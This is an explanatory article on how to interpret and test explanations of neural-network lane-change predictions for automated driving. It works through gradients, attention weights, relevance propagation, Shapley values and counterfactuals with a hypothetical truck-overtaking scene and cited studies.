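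Indicators are the most explicit cue to a lane change. *The PREVENTION Challenge* (Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2020) used 615 video clips of lane changes on highways around Madrid, and the driver signalled in 510 of them, or 83%. The researchers had removed clips that seemed unclear, so this isn't a general rate. They also cite earlier research in which some drivers signalled only after starting to change lanes. A glance in the mirror or over the shoulder may come before the signal, but it is hard to see from another car.

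### How early people notice

Quintanar and colleagues used their clips to test 72 people. Their average age was 24, and 79% had a driving licence. Each person watched 30 clips filmed from a moving car, ten each of left lane changes, right lane changes and no change. A red box marked the target vehicle. Participants pressed a key as soon as they noticed an upcoming lane change and then chose its direction.

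On average, people pressed the key 1.20 s after the labelled start of the manoeuvre and 1.68 s before the rear centre of the car was between the lanes. Quintanar and colleagues conclude that people cannot systematically anticipate lane changes. That is a little stronger than the data support, because the labelled start could be the first change in the car's path or the moment the indicator came on. In some clips, a person who pressed the key 1.20 s after the labelled start may therefore have done so before the car moved sideways. The 1.20 s also includes the time it takes to press the key.

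Participants made an average of 1.85 mistakes on the clips with no lane change, compared with 0.60 each on the left and right changes, mainly because they pressed the key when a car moved slightly within its lane. Tesla's cut-in detector gave the same kind of false alarm. Participants who waited longer tended to be more accurate. People, like the networks, seem to rely heavily on sideways movement, but the two can't be ranked directly because the recordings and tasks differ.

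### A written rule for cut-ins

A judgement about a cut-in can be transparent. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, and one of its annexes describes two models of a competent and careful driver. Simulations of these models help determine which collisions an automated car should be able to prevent.

The first model works in fixed steps:

1. The driver starts to perceive a cut-in when the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
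2. Perceiving the risk takes 0.4 s.
3. A further 0.75 s passes before the car starts to slow down.
4. Braking reaches 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s², within 0.6 s.

The model classes a cut-in as dangerous only if the ego vehicle would reach the other car in less than two seconds at their current speeds. In the worked example, the other car passes the 0.375 m threshold after 1.0 s. Braking could begin at about 2.2 s, just before the other car's centre crosses the line.

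Suppose the ego vehicle in the truck scene is 20 m behind the target and closing at 5 m/s. It would reach the target in four seconds, so the first model would not brake yet, and anyone can see why from the rule. Removing the truck would not change this decision, because the rule depends only on the position and movement of the ego vehicle and the car cutting in.

The second model has no fixed drift threshold. For a slower car ahead that is moving towards the ego vehicle, it first checks whether

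d_lat / v_lat < (d_lon + L_ego + L_other) / (v_ego − v_other) + 0.1

The left side is the time the other car needs to close the sideways gap d_lat at its sideways speed v_lat. The right side is 0.1 s plus the time the ego vehicle needs to pass the other car completely, given the distance d_lon between them and the lengths L of both cars. With a sideways gap of 1.5 m, a sideways speed of 0.4 m/s and two cars 4.5 m long, the left side is 3.75 s and the right side 5.9 s. The model therefore runs a second check of distance and speed to determine how hard to brake.

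Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes caused by cut-ins. They reconstructed each event and replaced the human driver's braking with each model's. The first model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three events. The second braked much earlier, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The sample included only events in which the human driver avoided a crash, so the first model's three crashes alone do not show that it is worse than an average driver. Its late braking is still a problem, because it is meant to represent a careful driver. Neither model matched human driving well, even though the rules of both can be read in full.

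### Movement and reasons to move

An explanation of the network's 0.80 prediction in the truck scene has to distinguish signs that the car has started to move over from signs that its driver has a reason to. If the network reacted only to the car's drift, "It is overtaking the truck" could correctly describe what the driver is doing without correctly explaining the prediction.

The two kinds of evidence also fail in different situations. A prediction based on drift comes late and is wrong when a car is only wandering in its lane. One based on the truck can come several seconds earlier, but it is wrong if the driver brakes instead. Frames from before any sideways movement are especially useful for testing whether a network uses the surrounding traffic, because they contain no drift.

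In dense traffic, the line between foreseeing a lane change and noticing one is less clear. *Towards Incorporating Contextual Knowledge into the Prediction of Driving Behavior* (2020) finds that drivers in the highD dataset tend to edge towards the lane marking for a long time, then move across abruptly once they reach a suitable gap. The drift shows that the driver wants to change lanes, but the timing depends on the gap.

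## What would count as an explanation of a prediction?

"Why did it say 0.80?" can be a question about the network, its training or the driver:

- **The network question:** what in this scene, and in this network's calculation, produced 0.80?
- **The training question:** why did training produce a network that responds this way?
- **The driver question:** why is the driver of the target vehicle likely to change lanes?

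"The car is catching up with a slower truck and has room to pass" answers the driver question, but whether it answers the network question depends on the network. Three hypothetical networks all give a probability of 0.80 in the truck scene. One responds only to the drift, another only to the truck, and the third gives a high probability if either cue is present. An engineer then edits the input and runs each network again.

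| Input | Drift network | Truck network | Either-cue network |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Truck removed | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Drift removed | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both removed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The truck makes no difference to the drift network's output, so the sentence about the truck is true of the driver but not of the network.

The training question can matter even when the network question has a clear answer. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) recounts the case of a medical model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk.

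Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that "why" can mean either how something came about or what it is for. Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because designers want them that way. Why a driver changed lanes has an answer of the second kind, "to get past the truck", but why a network predicted the lane change is only a question of how the output came about. Miller also distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which gives reasons a decision is good but may not describe the process behind it.

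The opposite mistake is to treat a fact about the network as a fact about drivers. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that an accurate report of which features a model relies on cannot show whether those features matter in the world. Even if researchers force a model's main steps to match those of the real process, the model can carry out each step differently. A network built around a graph of the causes of lane changes could therefore compute each link in a way unrelated to how drivers decide.

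### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse the two. One of their examples is a model that learns from human-written explanations to generate text about another model's decisions. For the drift network, such a model might well generate "overtaking a slower truck", because people write that about such scenes.

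They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on it, such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Miller points out that a less accurate but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better if the aim is to win people's trust. An explanation chosen to win trust would be a poor basis for a crash investigation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people should not judge an explanation's faithfulness by how good it looks, since anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. They add that a test should not reward explanations for matching what the model should have used, because wrong predictions need explaining too.

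Many existing tests are based on the assumption that models with the same predictions reach them in the same way. This is risky because the drift and truck networks could make the same predictions on every recorded scene for different reasons, and a test limited to those scenes would wrongly require the same explanation for both.

An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect it to be wrong for some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. For example, the explanation that a network responds to drift might describe it well on straight motorways but badly at entry ramps.

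### What would change the output

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation defines "produced" more exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), his account holds that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The intervention must affect E only through C. In the table, removing the truck from the input while keeping everything else fixed meets this condition.

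Removing the truck from the road would be a different intervention. Without a truck to pass, the driver might never have drifted, and then even the drift network would have given a low probability. The truck can therefore cause the drift network's output by influencing the driver, although it has no effect inside the network once the target's track is fixed. An engineer who says "the truck caused the prediction" has to specify whether the effect was through the driver or inside the network.

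On Woodward's account, an explanation must also answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A formula that relates the output to sideways speed answers more of these questions than the statement "it drifted". Most such formulas hold only within limits, just as Hooke's law holds only until a spring is stretched too far. Finding the same formula in another manufacturer's network would show that it applies more widely, but would not explain this network's output any better.

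Philosophers disagree about how much mechanism an explanation needs. A drug trial can show that a drug works without showing how, and some hold that an explanation is incomplete without the relevant parts and steps. Others reply that detail can make an explanation worse. For example, smoking explains most cases of lung cancer, while any single carcinogen in the smoke explains only some. Similarly, sideways speed may explain the 0.80 better than a list of ten thousand weights, provided we can use it to predict how the output changes.

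### Contrast and selection

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the alternative unstated. The slower truck is a good answer to "Why would it pull out rather than carry on as before?" but a poor answer to "Why would it pull out rather than brake?", because it is a reason to do either. The gap in the left lane answers the second question better. For "Why is the prediction 0.80 now and not two seconds ago?", the drift may be the best answer, since the truck was already there.

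Some philosophers doubt that every explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the objection that traditional theories of explanation can already deal with contrasts, but still considers contrastive explanations worth pursuing because they are easier to generate than complete ones. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes them from counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change to the input that would alter the outcome. The two are hard to tell apart when there are only two possible outcomes. But when a network can predict "left", "keep" or "right", the smallest change that stops it predicting "left" may not lead to the alternative the person had in mind.

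Miller also finds that people select one or two causes from a long list and seldom expect all of them. They find statistical patterns unsatisfying without a cause. But the faithful explanation of a network's prediction may be only a statistical pattern, such as that cars at 30 m/s in the right lane of the recordings rarely stayed there. A passenger would probably prefer the explanation about the truck to this one.

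### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton found no agreed definition of interpretability and separated several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, as with the two-second rule for dangerous cut-ins in UN Regulation No. 157. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. MTR is not decomposable, because the 256 unlabelled numbers in each of its tokens have no intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model will provably reach a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

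Post-hoc explanations, such as a highlighted image or a similar past case, give information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Human drivers can offer this kind of explanation but none of the other kinds of transparency.

A simple model may be interpretable in one sense but not another. Lipton points out that a long enough list of rules is harder to follow than a small neural network. A single weight can also mislead, because the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and weakened immunity. Calling a lane-change predictor "interpretable" is therefore uninformative unless the developer says in which sense.

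### Retraining, new scenes and failures

Developers retrain predictors and use them on new roads, so an explanation has to do more than account for one output. One requirement is stability under retraining. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of a predictor called QEANet on the same data, changing only the random seed. For each surrounding vehicle, they scored whether its presence made the forecast for the target better or worse. A single copy gave consistent results over five runs, but results differed between the five copies almost as much as if a coin toss had decided each one, in which case all five would match for about one vehicle in sixteen.

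The scores can differ between copies and still be faithful, because the copies may have learned different things. But an explanation that is correct for one copy may be wrong after the next software update, even if average accuracy stays the same.

An explanation also needs to cover new scenes. One drawn from light motorway traffic should come with the conditions under which it holds, and engineers should check it in queues, on bends and where lanes end. Predictions can also change the traffic itself. A car that slows for every predicted cut-in opens the gap the other driver needs, which may make cut-ins more common than in the recordings.

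An explanation should also help engineers predict failures. Lipton says trust depends partly on which cases a model gets right, and that human supervision may always help if the model fails where people would succeed. If the explanation is that a network responds only to drift, then before collecting test scenes, engineers can write down where it should fail, such as on cars that wander within their lane. If the failures occur elsewhere, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

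### Deleting and inserting inputs

An attribution method scores how much each input contributed to an output. A deletion test removes inputs from the highest score to the lowest. If the scores are faithful, the output should change quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty scene and adds inputs in the same order.

The two tests can give conflicting results, as they do for the either-cue network. Deleting the truck leaves the output at 0.80, so the truck seems unimportant. Inserting the truck into a scene with neither cue raises the output from 0.10 to 0.80, so the truck seems sufficient on its own. Both results are correct. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests usually rely on the assumption that inputs contribute independently, which isn't true here.

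Jost and colleagues added surrounding vehicles to scenes from nuScenes, a set of urban driving recordings, starting with those that helped QEANet most. The minADE, taken over ten proposed paths, was 1.12 m with no surrounding vehicles, 0.96 m with only the helpful ones and 1.05 m with all of them. Some of the gain comes from the selection itself, because the researchers used the recorded future to identify the helpful vehicles. The test also measures accuracy, and a vehicle can change the prediction a great deal without making it more accurate, so the result does not directly answer the network question.

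Passing a deletion or insertion test shows that the scores rank inputs roughly by their effect under those edits, but not how the network combines the inputs. The edits can also create unrealistic scenes, such as a queue of cars braking for no visible reason, and the output may partly reflect how unusual the scene is.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network learned should change if someone destroys what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, attributions that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage. In another, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could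 only memorise.

Simple gradients and GradCAM passed. Simple gradients measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, and GradCAM works with a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back, produced nearly the same maps however the weights changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. In a camera image of the truck scene, such a method could outline the truck crisply even if the network had learned nothing about traffic.

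With integrated gradients, which add up gradients between a blank image and the real one, a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for an output from evidence against it, were scrambled almost immediately. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that a bird similarly remained visible with layer-wise relevance propagation, another common attribution method.

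*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Passing it shows that the map depends on the weights, but a map with every sign reversed would depend on them just as much and be wrong. A failure also needs careful interpretation, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

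### Intervening on activations

Researchers can also edit the numbers inside a network. In the truck scene, they might replace the activations thought to represent the truck with those from the same scene without it. If the output falls from 0.80, the edited activations affect the prediction. To conclude that the truck information caused the fall, they must also show that the edit changed no other information.

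That is difficult when one number encodes several facts, as in the earlier example, where A is the truck signal plus the drift signal and B is the truck signal minus the drift signal. With both signals at 1, A is 2 and B is 0. Removing the truck should change A to 1 and B to −1. If a researcher changes only A, to 1, the truck signal falls to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, but the drift signal also falls to (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. Either change could then explain a lower output. The edit fails Woodward's condition because it can also affect the output through the drift signal.

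### Asking people to predict the network

In another test, people see a scene and an explanation, then guess what the network will output. Jacovi and Goldberg report this as a way to test explanations that cannot produce predictions themselves. Comparing these guesses with those of people who see only the scenes would show how much the explanations improve them.

An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the model's reasoning, so the choice of task matters when judging explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlights don't show how it reached its answer. A driving display could do the same by highlighting a nearby car for good predictions and a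 patch of sky for bad ones.

Asking people to guess the network's output is a more direct test, but the explanation can reveal the answer. Anyone who reads "it is about to overtake the truck" can guess that the output was high. Asking about a changed scene, such as the same drift with no truck ahead, is more informative. These readers would probably expect the output to fall, and they would be wrong about the drift network. If they guess correctly over many changed scenes, they have learned from the explanation how the output varies, though the network may compute it quite differently from the way the explanation describes.

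## Which facts about the scene made the difference?

Attribution methods answer the network question with a list of scores, one for each input. Counterfactual methods answer it with an edited scene that would have produced a different prediction. A formula with three fixed numbers is enough to show how several of them work:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = −2.6 + 5d + 8c

In this formula, p is the probability of a lane change, d is the target's drift towards the line, in metres, and c is its closing speed on the truck divided by the distance between them. In the truck scene, d = 0.4 and c = 6/25 = 0.24, so z = 1.32 and p = 0.79. The formula can stand in for the network that gave 0.80, though no real network is this simple.

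### Gradients

Gradient saliency scores each input by how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly:

sᵢ = |∂f / ∂xᵢ|

The stand-in's score for drift is 5p(1 − p) = 0.83 per metre, so one more centimetre of drift would raise the probability by about 0.008. Its score for closing speed is 0.053 per m/s. An engineer can get such scores for a large network from a single backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust the weights.

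The ranking depends on the units. If the engineer measures drift in centimetres instead of metres, drift's score falls from 0.83 to 0.0083, below that of closing speed, although the network is the same. Multiplying each score by the input's value removes this problem and gives 0.33 for drift and 0.32 for closing speed. But this assumes zero is a sensible point of comparison, which is reasonable for drift and less so for a car's position on a map.

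Gradients also describe only small changes. Suppose the target had drifted 0.8 m and was closing on the truck at 9 m/s. The probability would be 0.986, and the gradient for drift would fall to 0.07 per metre because the output can hardly rise any further. The drift is twice as large and its score is less than a tenth of what it was. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a chosen starting point x′ to the real input x:

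IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The probability rises from 0.07 at the starting point, where d = 0 and c = 0, to 0.79 in the original truck scene. The method attributes 0.37 of this rise to d and 0.35 to c. A different starting point would give different scores.

With a camera image, the inputs are pixels. *What Do They See?* (2026) points out that pixel maps are hard to check in dense traffic and can confuse an object's importance with the effects of its position or of objects in front of it. A bright patch on the truck's rear doors doesn't show whether the network used the truck's speed, its distance or just its presence.

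### Attention weights

Attention weights look like an explanation that needs no extra computation, because the network has already calculated them to make its prediction. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes them as importance weights for neighbouring road users. In the earlier attention example, the truck had a weight of 0.67, which would make it look like the main reason for the prediction.

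But the target's token receives the product aᵢⱼvⱼ, so the values matter as well as the weights. Suppose one number in the value lists matters for overtaking, and it is 0.1 for the truck and 2.0 for the free left lane. The truck then contributes 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.067, and the lane contributes 0.24 × 2.0 = 0.48, about seven times as much. If the two values were equal, swapping the two weights would not change the result.

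In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested how well attention weights explain the predictions of LSTM networks that process text. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball.

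For the second test, they took a review that the network had scored at 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative, with much of the attention on the word "waste". They found another set of attention weights that emphasised the word "was" and left the score at 0.01. A reader shown the second set would have explained the same score quite differently.

In a simpler network that processes each word separately before applying attention, the agreement between attention weights and gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. An LSTM first mixes each word with its neighbours, so a weight on one word is partly a weight on the others. The same problem arises in MTR, where a weight on a piece of lane may be due to the truck.

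Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the altered weights. When a network reduces a review of about 179 words to one number, many sets of weights can give that number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the weights can provide an explanation even if other explanations are possible.

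Attention barely helped on some of the text tasks, so it isn't surprising that changing the weights does little harm there. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word in the AG News articles the same weight, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, the same change lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then copied the attention weights from a trained LSTM into a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network reached an F1 of 0.753 with the copied weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. Alternative weights from a network they had trained to differ from the original gave only 0.503. Attention weights are therefore not arbitrary, since they mark words that are also informative to another model. For the truck scene, though, this comes closer to answering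 the driver question than the network question, because a slower truck would be useful to almost any predictor, whether or not this network's output depended on it.

Whether a network can be trained to have misleading attention weights also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried and failed to produce such weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A predictor that outputs 64 paths may similarly allow fewer alternative weights than a yes-or-no classifier.

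### Attention in driving networks

Some of the most direct evidence from driving comes from a planner. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) describes a network that steers the ego vehicle using a front camera. The researchers grouped the bright areas of its attention maps into blobs, blacked out each blob in the image and measured whether the steering got worse. On two sets of recordings, 62% and 58% of the blobs had no real effect. The test may overstate how many blobs are irrelevant, because if either lane marking is enough to steer by, blacking out one at a time makes both seem irrelevant.

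*Attentional Bottleneck*, a 2020 paper also about a planner, shows cases in which the attention map misses the correct cause of the car's behaviour. It leaves open whether the network ignored that cause or used it without the map showing it.

In *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction*, Scheel, Nagaraja and colleagues (2019) predicted other vehicles' lane changes using an LSTM with attention over five groups of inputs: the target vehicle's own motion, the traffic in its lane, the traffic in the lane to its left, the traffic in the lane to its right, and the street layout. They trained it on 3,184 lane changes from NGSIM and, separately, on 830 recorded by a fleet of cars. Because the groups differ in scale, they computed the derivative of the predicted class with respect to each attention weight instead of displaying the raw weights. The derivative can also show that a group counts against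 a prediction.

They then made two versions of one recorded scene. In the first, the target was rapidly approaching a car ahead, and the traffic in its own lane counted against "follow" and in favour of "left". In the second, they removed the car ahead, and the contribution reversed. This pair is better evidence than an attention map alone because the researchers changed the scene and compared the results. But they built both versions to illustrate the method, so the pair does not show how often the method's scores are right.

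*Curb Your Attention* (2024) changes the attention weights in a predictor based on MTR, shifting them towards vehicles that a separate network has classed as causes of the target's movement. A map of these weights therefore partly shows the separate network's classifications, which could also be wrong.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the predicted class and passes it back through the network until it reaches the inputs. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

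Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + ε)] Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, xᵢ is the output of unit i in the layer before it, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and receives 3 from the truck and 1 from the drift, it passes 0.6 back to the truck and 0.2 to the drift. The method's main assumption is that the output is a fixed quantity divided among the inputs, so the total relevance stays about the same from layer to layer.

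Contributions with opposite signs make the shares harder to interpret. If the unit receives 3 from the truck and −2 from the drift, their sum is 1, so the truck gets 2.4 and the drift gets −1.6. Two inputs that nearly cancel can both get very large scores. A larger ε reduces these scores but loses some of the total.

Wehner and colleagues applied LRP to an LSTM lane-change predictor in 2022. Their data came from Providentia++, a system of cameras that tracks every vehicle along the motorway between Munich and its airport. The network received the position, speed in two directions, heading and number of lanes on each side for the target vehicle and each of its six nearest neighbours. This gave 49 numbers per frame, or 196 over the four frames, which cover 1.5 s.

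An LSTM multiplies values by gates, as in the term iₜ ⊙ gₜ, so LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between the two. Wehner and colleagues assigned all of it to the value gₜ and none to the gate iₜ, on the grounds that gates only control the flow of information. This rule could hide the truck's influence. If the truck's distance sets the gate and the drift supplies the value, the truck determines whether the drift affects the prediction at all, yet the drift gets all the relevance.

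Wehner and colleagues also had to devise a new LRP rule for layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the average from a list of numbers and rescales the result. They checked the rule with a deletion test on up to 2,315 scenes. After nine steps, an older rule did worse than hiding inputs at random. The new rule did much better, though integrated gradients were even more faithful. They chose LRP because it was about ten times faster and they wanted explanations in real time.

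The study doesn't report the predictor's accuracy, and refers readers to the 2018 paper by Patel and colleagues that proposed the network. Scheel and colleagues had tested a network from that work on NGSIM, where it correctly classified 55.5% of left-change frames and 47.5% of right-change frames and ranked last of six methods. Their version of the network and their data differ from the Munich system's, so these figures are only a rough guide to the Munich predictor's accuracy.

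The study doesn't establish which inputs mattered at which moment either. Since a driver can't read 196 scores, Wehner and colleagues added them up over all four frames and combined them into two scores per vehicle, one for movement and one for position. The display shows the three highest. Adding over time hides whether the truck mattered before the drift did. Each combined score is also an average, of three numbers for movement or four for position, so the ranking can differ from one based on totals. If a car's movement scores total 0.30 and its position scores total 0.36, the display ranks movement first, at 0.10 against 0.09.

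*On the Road to Clarity* (2024) later applied LRP to an LSTM that predicts camera scenes in a driver-assistance system, and compared the areas LRP highlighted with a model of where human drivers look. This comparison tests whether the explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to how the network made its prediction.

### A ranking from 2026

In *From Observation to Prediction*, Abouras and Elias (2026) trained an LSTM on highD and on exiD. The network received 150 numbers from five frames, spanning about a fifth of a second: the target's position, speed and acceleration, and the distance, relative speed and relative acceleration of eight neighbours. When the classes were equally common, accuracy on highD was 97.8% one second ahead and 94.6% four seconds ahead. On exiD, which covers entries and exits, it was 82.8% and 76.9%.

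They also list the 15 most influential inputs for each manoeuvre. The target's absolute position takes the first seven places for "left", and the distance to the vehicle ahead comes fifteenth. No speed or acceleration appears in any of the three lists. Taken literally, this would mean the network relied on where the car was in the recording and made little use of how it was moving.

The result has at least two possible explanations. The network may have used position along the road as a shortcut, since near an exit it shows how soon a car must leave. In that case, the network would do badly on a different stretch of motorway. Alternatively, the network may have calculated sideways speed by subtracting the position in one frame from the position in a later one. It would then depend on the drift, but the drift's importance would appear under position in the scores. Abouras and Elias do not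 explain how they computed the ranking, so it can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to move every vehicle in a scene 100 m along the road without changing anything else.

Manzour and colleagues describe a related problem for lane-change predictors in general. Many networks receive distance, closing speed and time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed (for the truck here, 25/6 = 4.2 s). If time to collision gets a high score, the score alone doesn't show whether it is the direct reason for the prediction or only passes on the effect of closing speed.

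### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a prediction, the players are the inputs and the payout is the output. The method runs the network with every possible subset S of the n inputs and averages how much input i adds:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum covers every subset S that excludes input i, and v(S) is the output when the network receives only the inputs in S. The factor in square brackets weights every order of adding the inputs equally.

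Suppose an engineer groups the truck scene into three inputs: the target's own motion M, the truck T and the gap in the left lane G. The network gives these outputs:

| Inputs kept | None | M | T | G | M, T | M, G | T, G | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Three inputs can be added in six orders. In the order M, T, G, the output rises from 0.10 to 0.60, then to 0.75 and then to 0.80.

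| Order | M adds | T adds | G adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, T, G | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| M, G, T | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| T, M, G | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| T, G, M | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| G, M, T | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| G, T, M | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.517 | 0.142 | 0.042 |

Apart from rounding, the averages sum to 0.70, the difference between the full output of 0.80 and the 0.10 that the network gives with no inputs. The target's own motion accounts for about three quarters of that difference. The gap adds nothing on its own but adds 0.10 when the truck is already among the inputs, which fits the idea that a free lane matters mostly to a driver with a reason to use it.

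The averages don't show that interaction. Suppose a network gives 0.80 only if both the drift and the truck are present, and 0.10 otherwise. Each cue gets 0.35, just as in the either-cue network from the previous section. But removing the truck would cut this network's output to 0.10, while the either-cue network's output would stay the same. An engineer who needs to know what happens without the truck has to look at the separate outputs.

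The exact calculation also requires 2ⁿ runs of the model for n inputs, according to Jost and colleagues. That is eight runs for three inputs, about a million for twenty, and about 10⁵⁹ for the 196 inputs in the Munich system. Researchers therefore group the inputs, as in the example, or estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

Like Jost and colleagues, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) use the model's error rather than its prediction as the payout to be divided in *You Mostly Walk Alone*. Such scores help to show whether a predictor benefits from information about the surrounding traffic, but they do not directly show which facts about the scene led the network to its prediction.

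### Replacing a withheld input

A network needs a complete input to run, so the engineer has to replace whatever they withhold, and the choice of replacement affects the answer. In the example, the engineer replaces the target's motion with that of a car that holds its lane without drifting, the truck with empty road, and the gap with another car.

Makansi and colleagues replace the target's past track with a vehicle that stands still. On a motorway, this could bring the output close to zero whatever the traffic. Suppose the four outputs without M all drop to 0.01. Alternatively, an engineer could replace the target's motion with motions recorded in similar traffic. Many cars closing on a truck are already drifting, so the output with only T might rise from 0.20 to 0.40, and with T and G from 0.30 to 0.55. If the remaining outputs stay as they were, the contributions are:

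| Replacement for the target's motion | M | T | G | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its lane | 0.517 | 0.142 | 0.042 | 0.70 |
| Stands still | 0.690 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.79 |
| Typical of similar traffic | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.70 |

The truck's share more than triples from the second row to the third, although the network and the recorded scene are the same. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) uses SHAP, a popular software version of Shapley values, and claims that these values "faithfully represent the proportional impact of each feature". The table shows that this can be true only relative to a chosen replacement.

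Replacing inputs with values from similar traffic can even give credit to an input that the network ignores. The drift network from the previous section outputs 0.80 with drift and 0.10 without. Suppose 30% of recorded cars closing on a truck are drifting, and almost no others are. If the engineer keeps the truck and withholds the drift, the average output is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.31. The truck is then credited with half of the rise from 0.10 to 0.31, about 0.11, because its presence makes drift more likely in the recordings. Makansi and colleagues report an argument by Janzing and others that withholding an input is an intervention, so the replacement should come from the whole dataset, whatever the remaining inputs are. The truck would then get zero, which is the right answer to the network question.

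However, replacing values independently can produce impossible scenes. If an engineer replaces the time to collision but keeps the distance and the closing speed, the network receives three inconsistent numbers, and its training does not establish what the output should be. Removing whole vehicles, as Makansi and colleagues do with neighbours, avoids this particular inconsistency.

### The smallest change that flips the prediction

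A counterfactual explanation is the result of a search. The engineer looks for the scene x′ that is closest to the real scene x among those for which the network gives a different answer:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.5

With the stand-in formula, the probability is 0.5 when z = 0, so the search looks for a change that lowers 5d + 8c to 2.6. If only the drift changes, it must fall from 0.4 m to 0.136 m. If only the closing speed changes, it must fall from 6 m/s to about 1.9 m/s. Moving the truck from 25 m to 80 m ahead would also be enough on its own. Each result can be written as a sentence that a person can check, such as "with about 26 cm less drift, the network would have predicted that the car stays in its lane".

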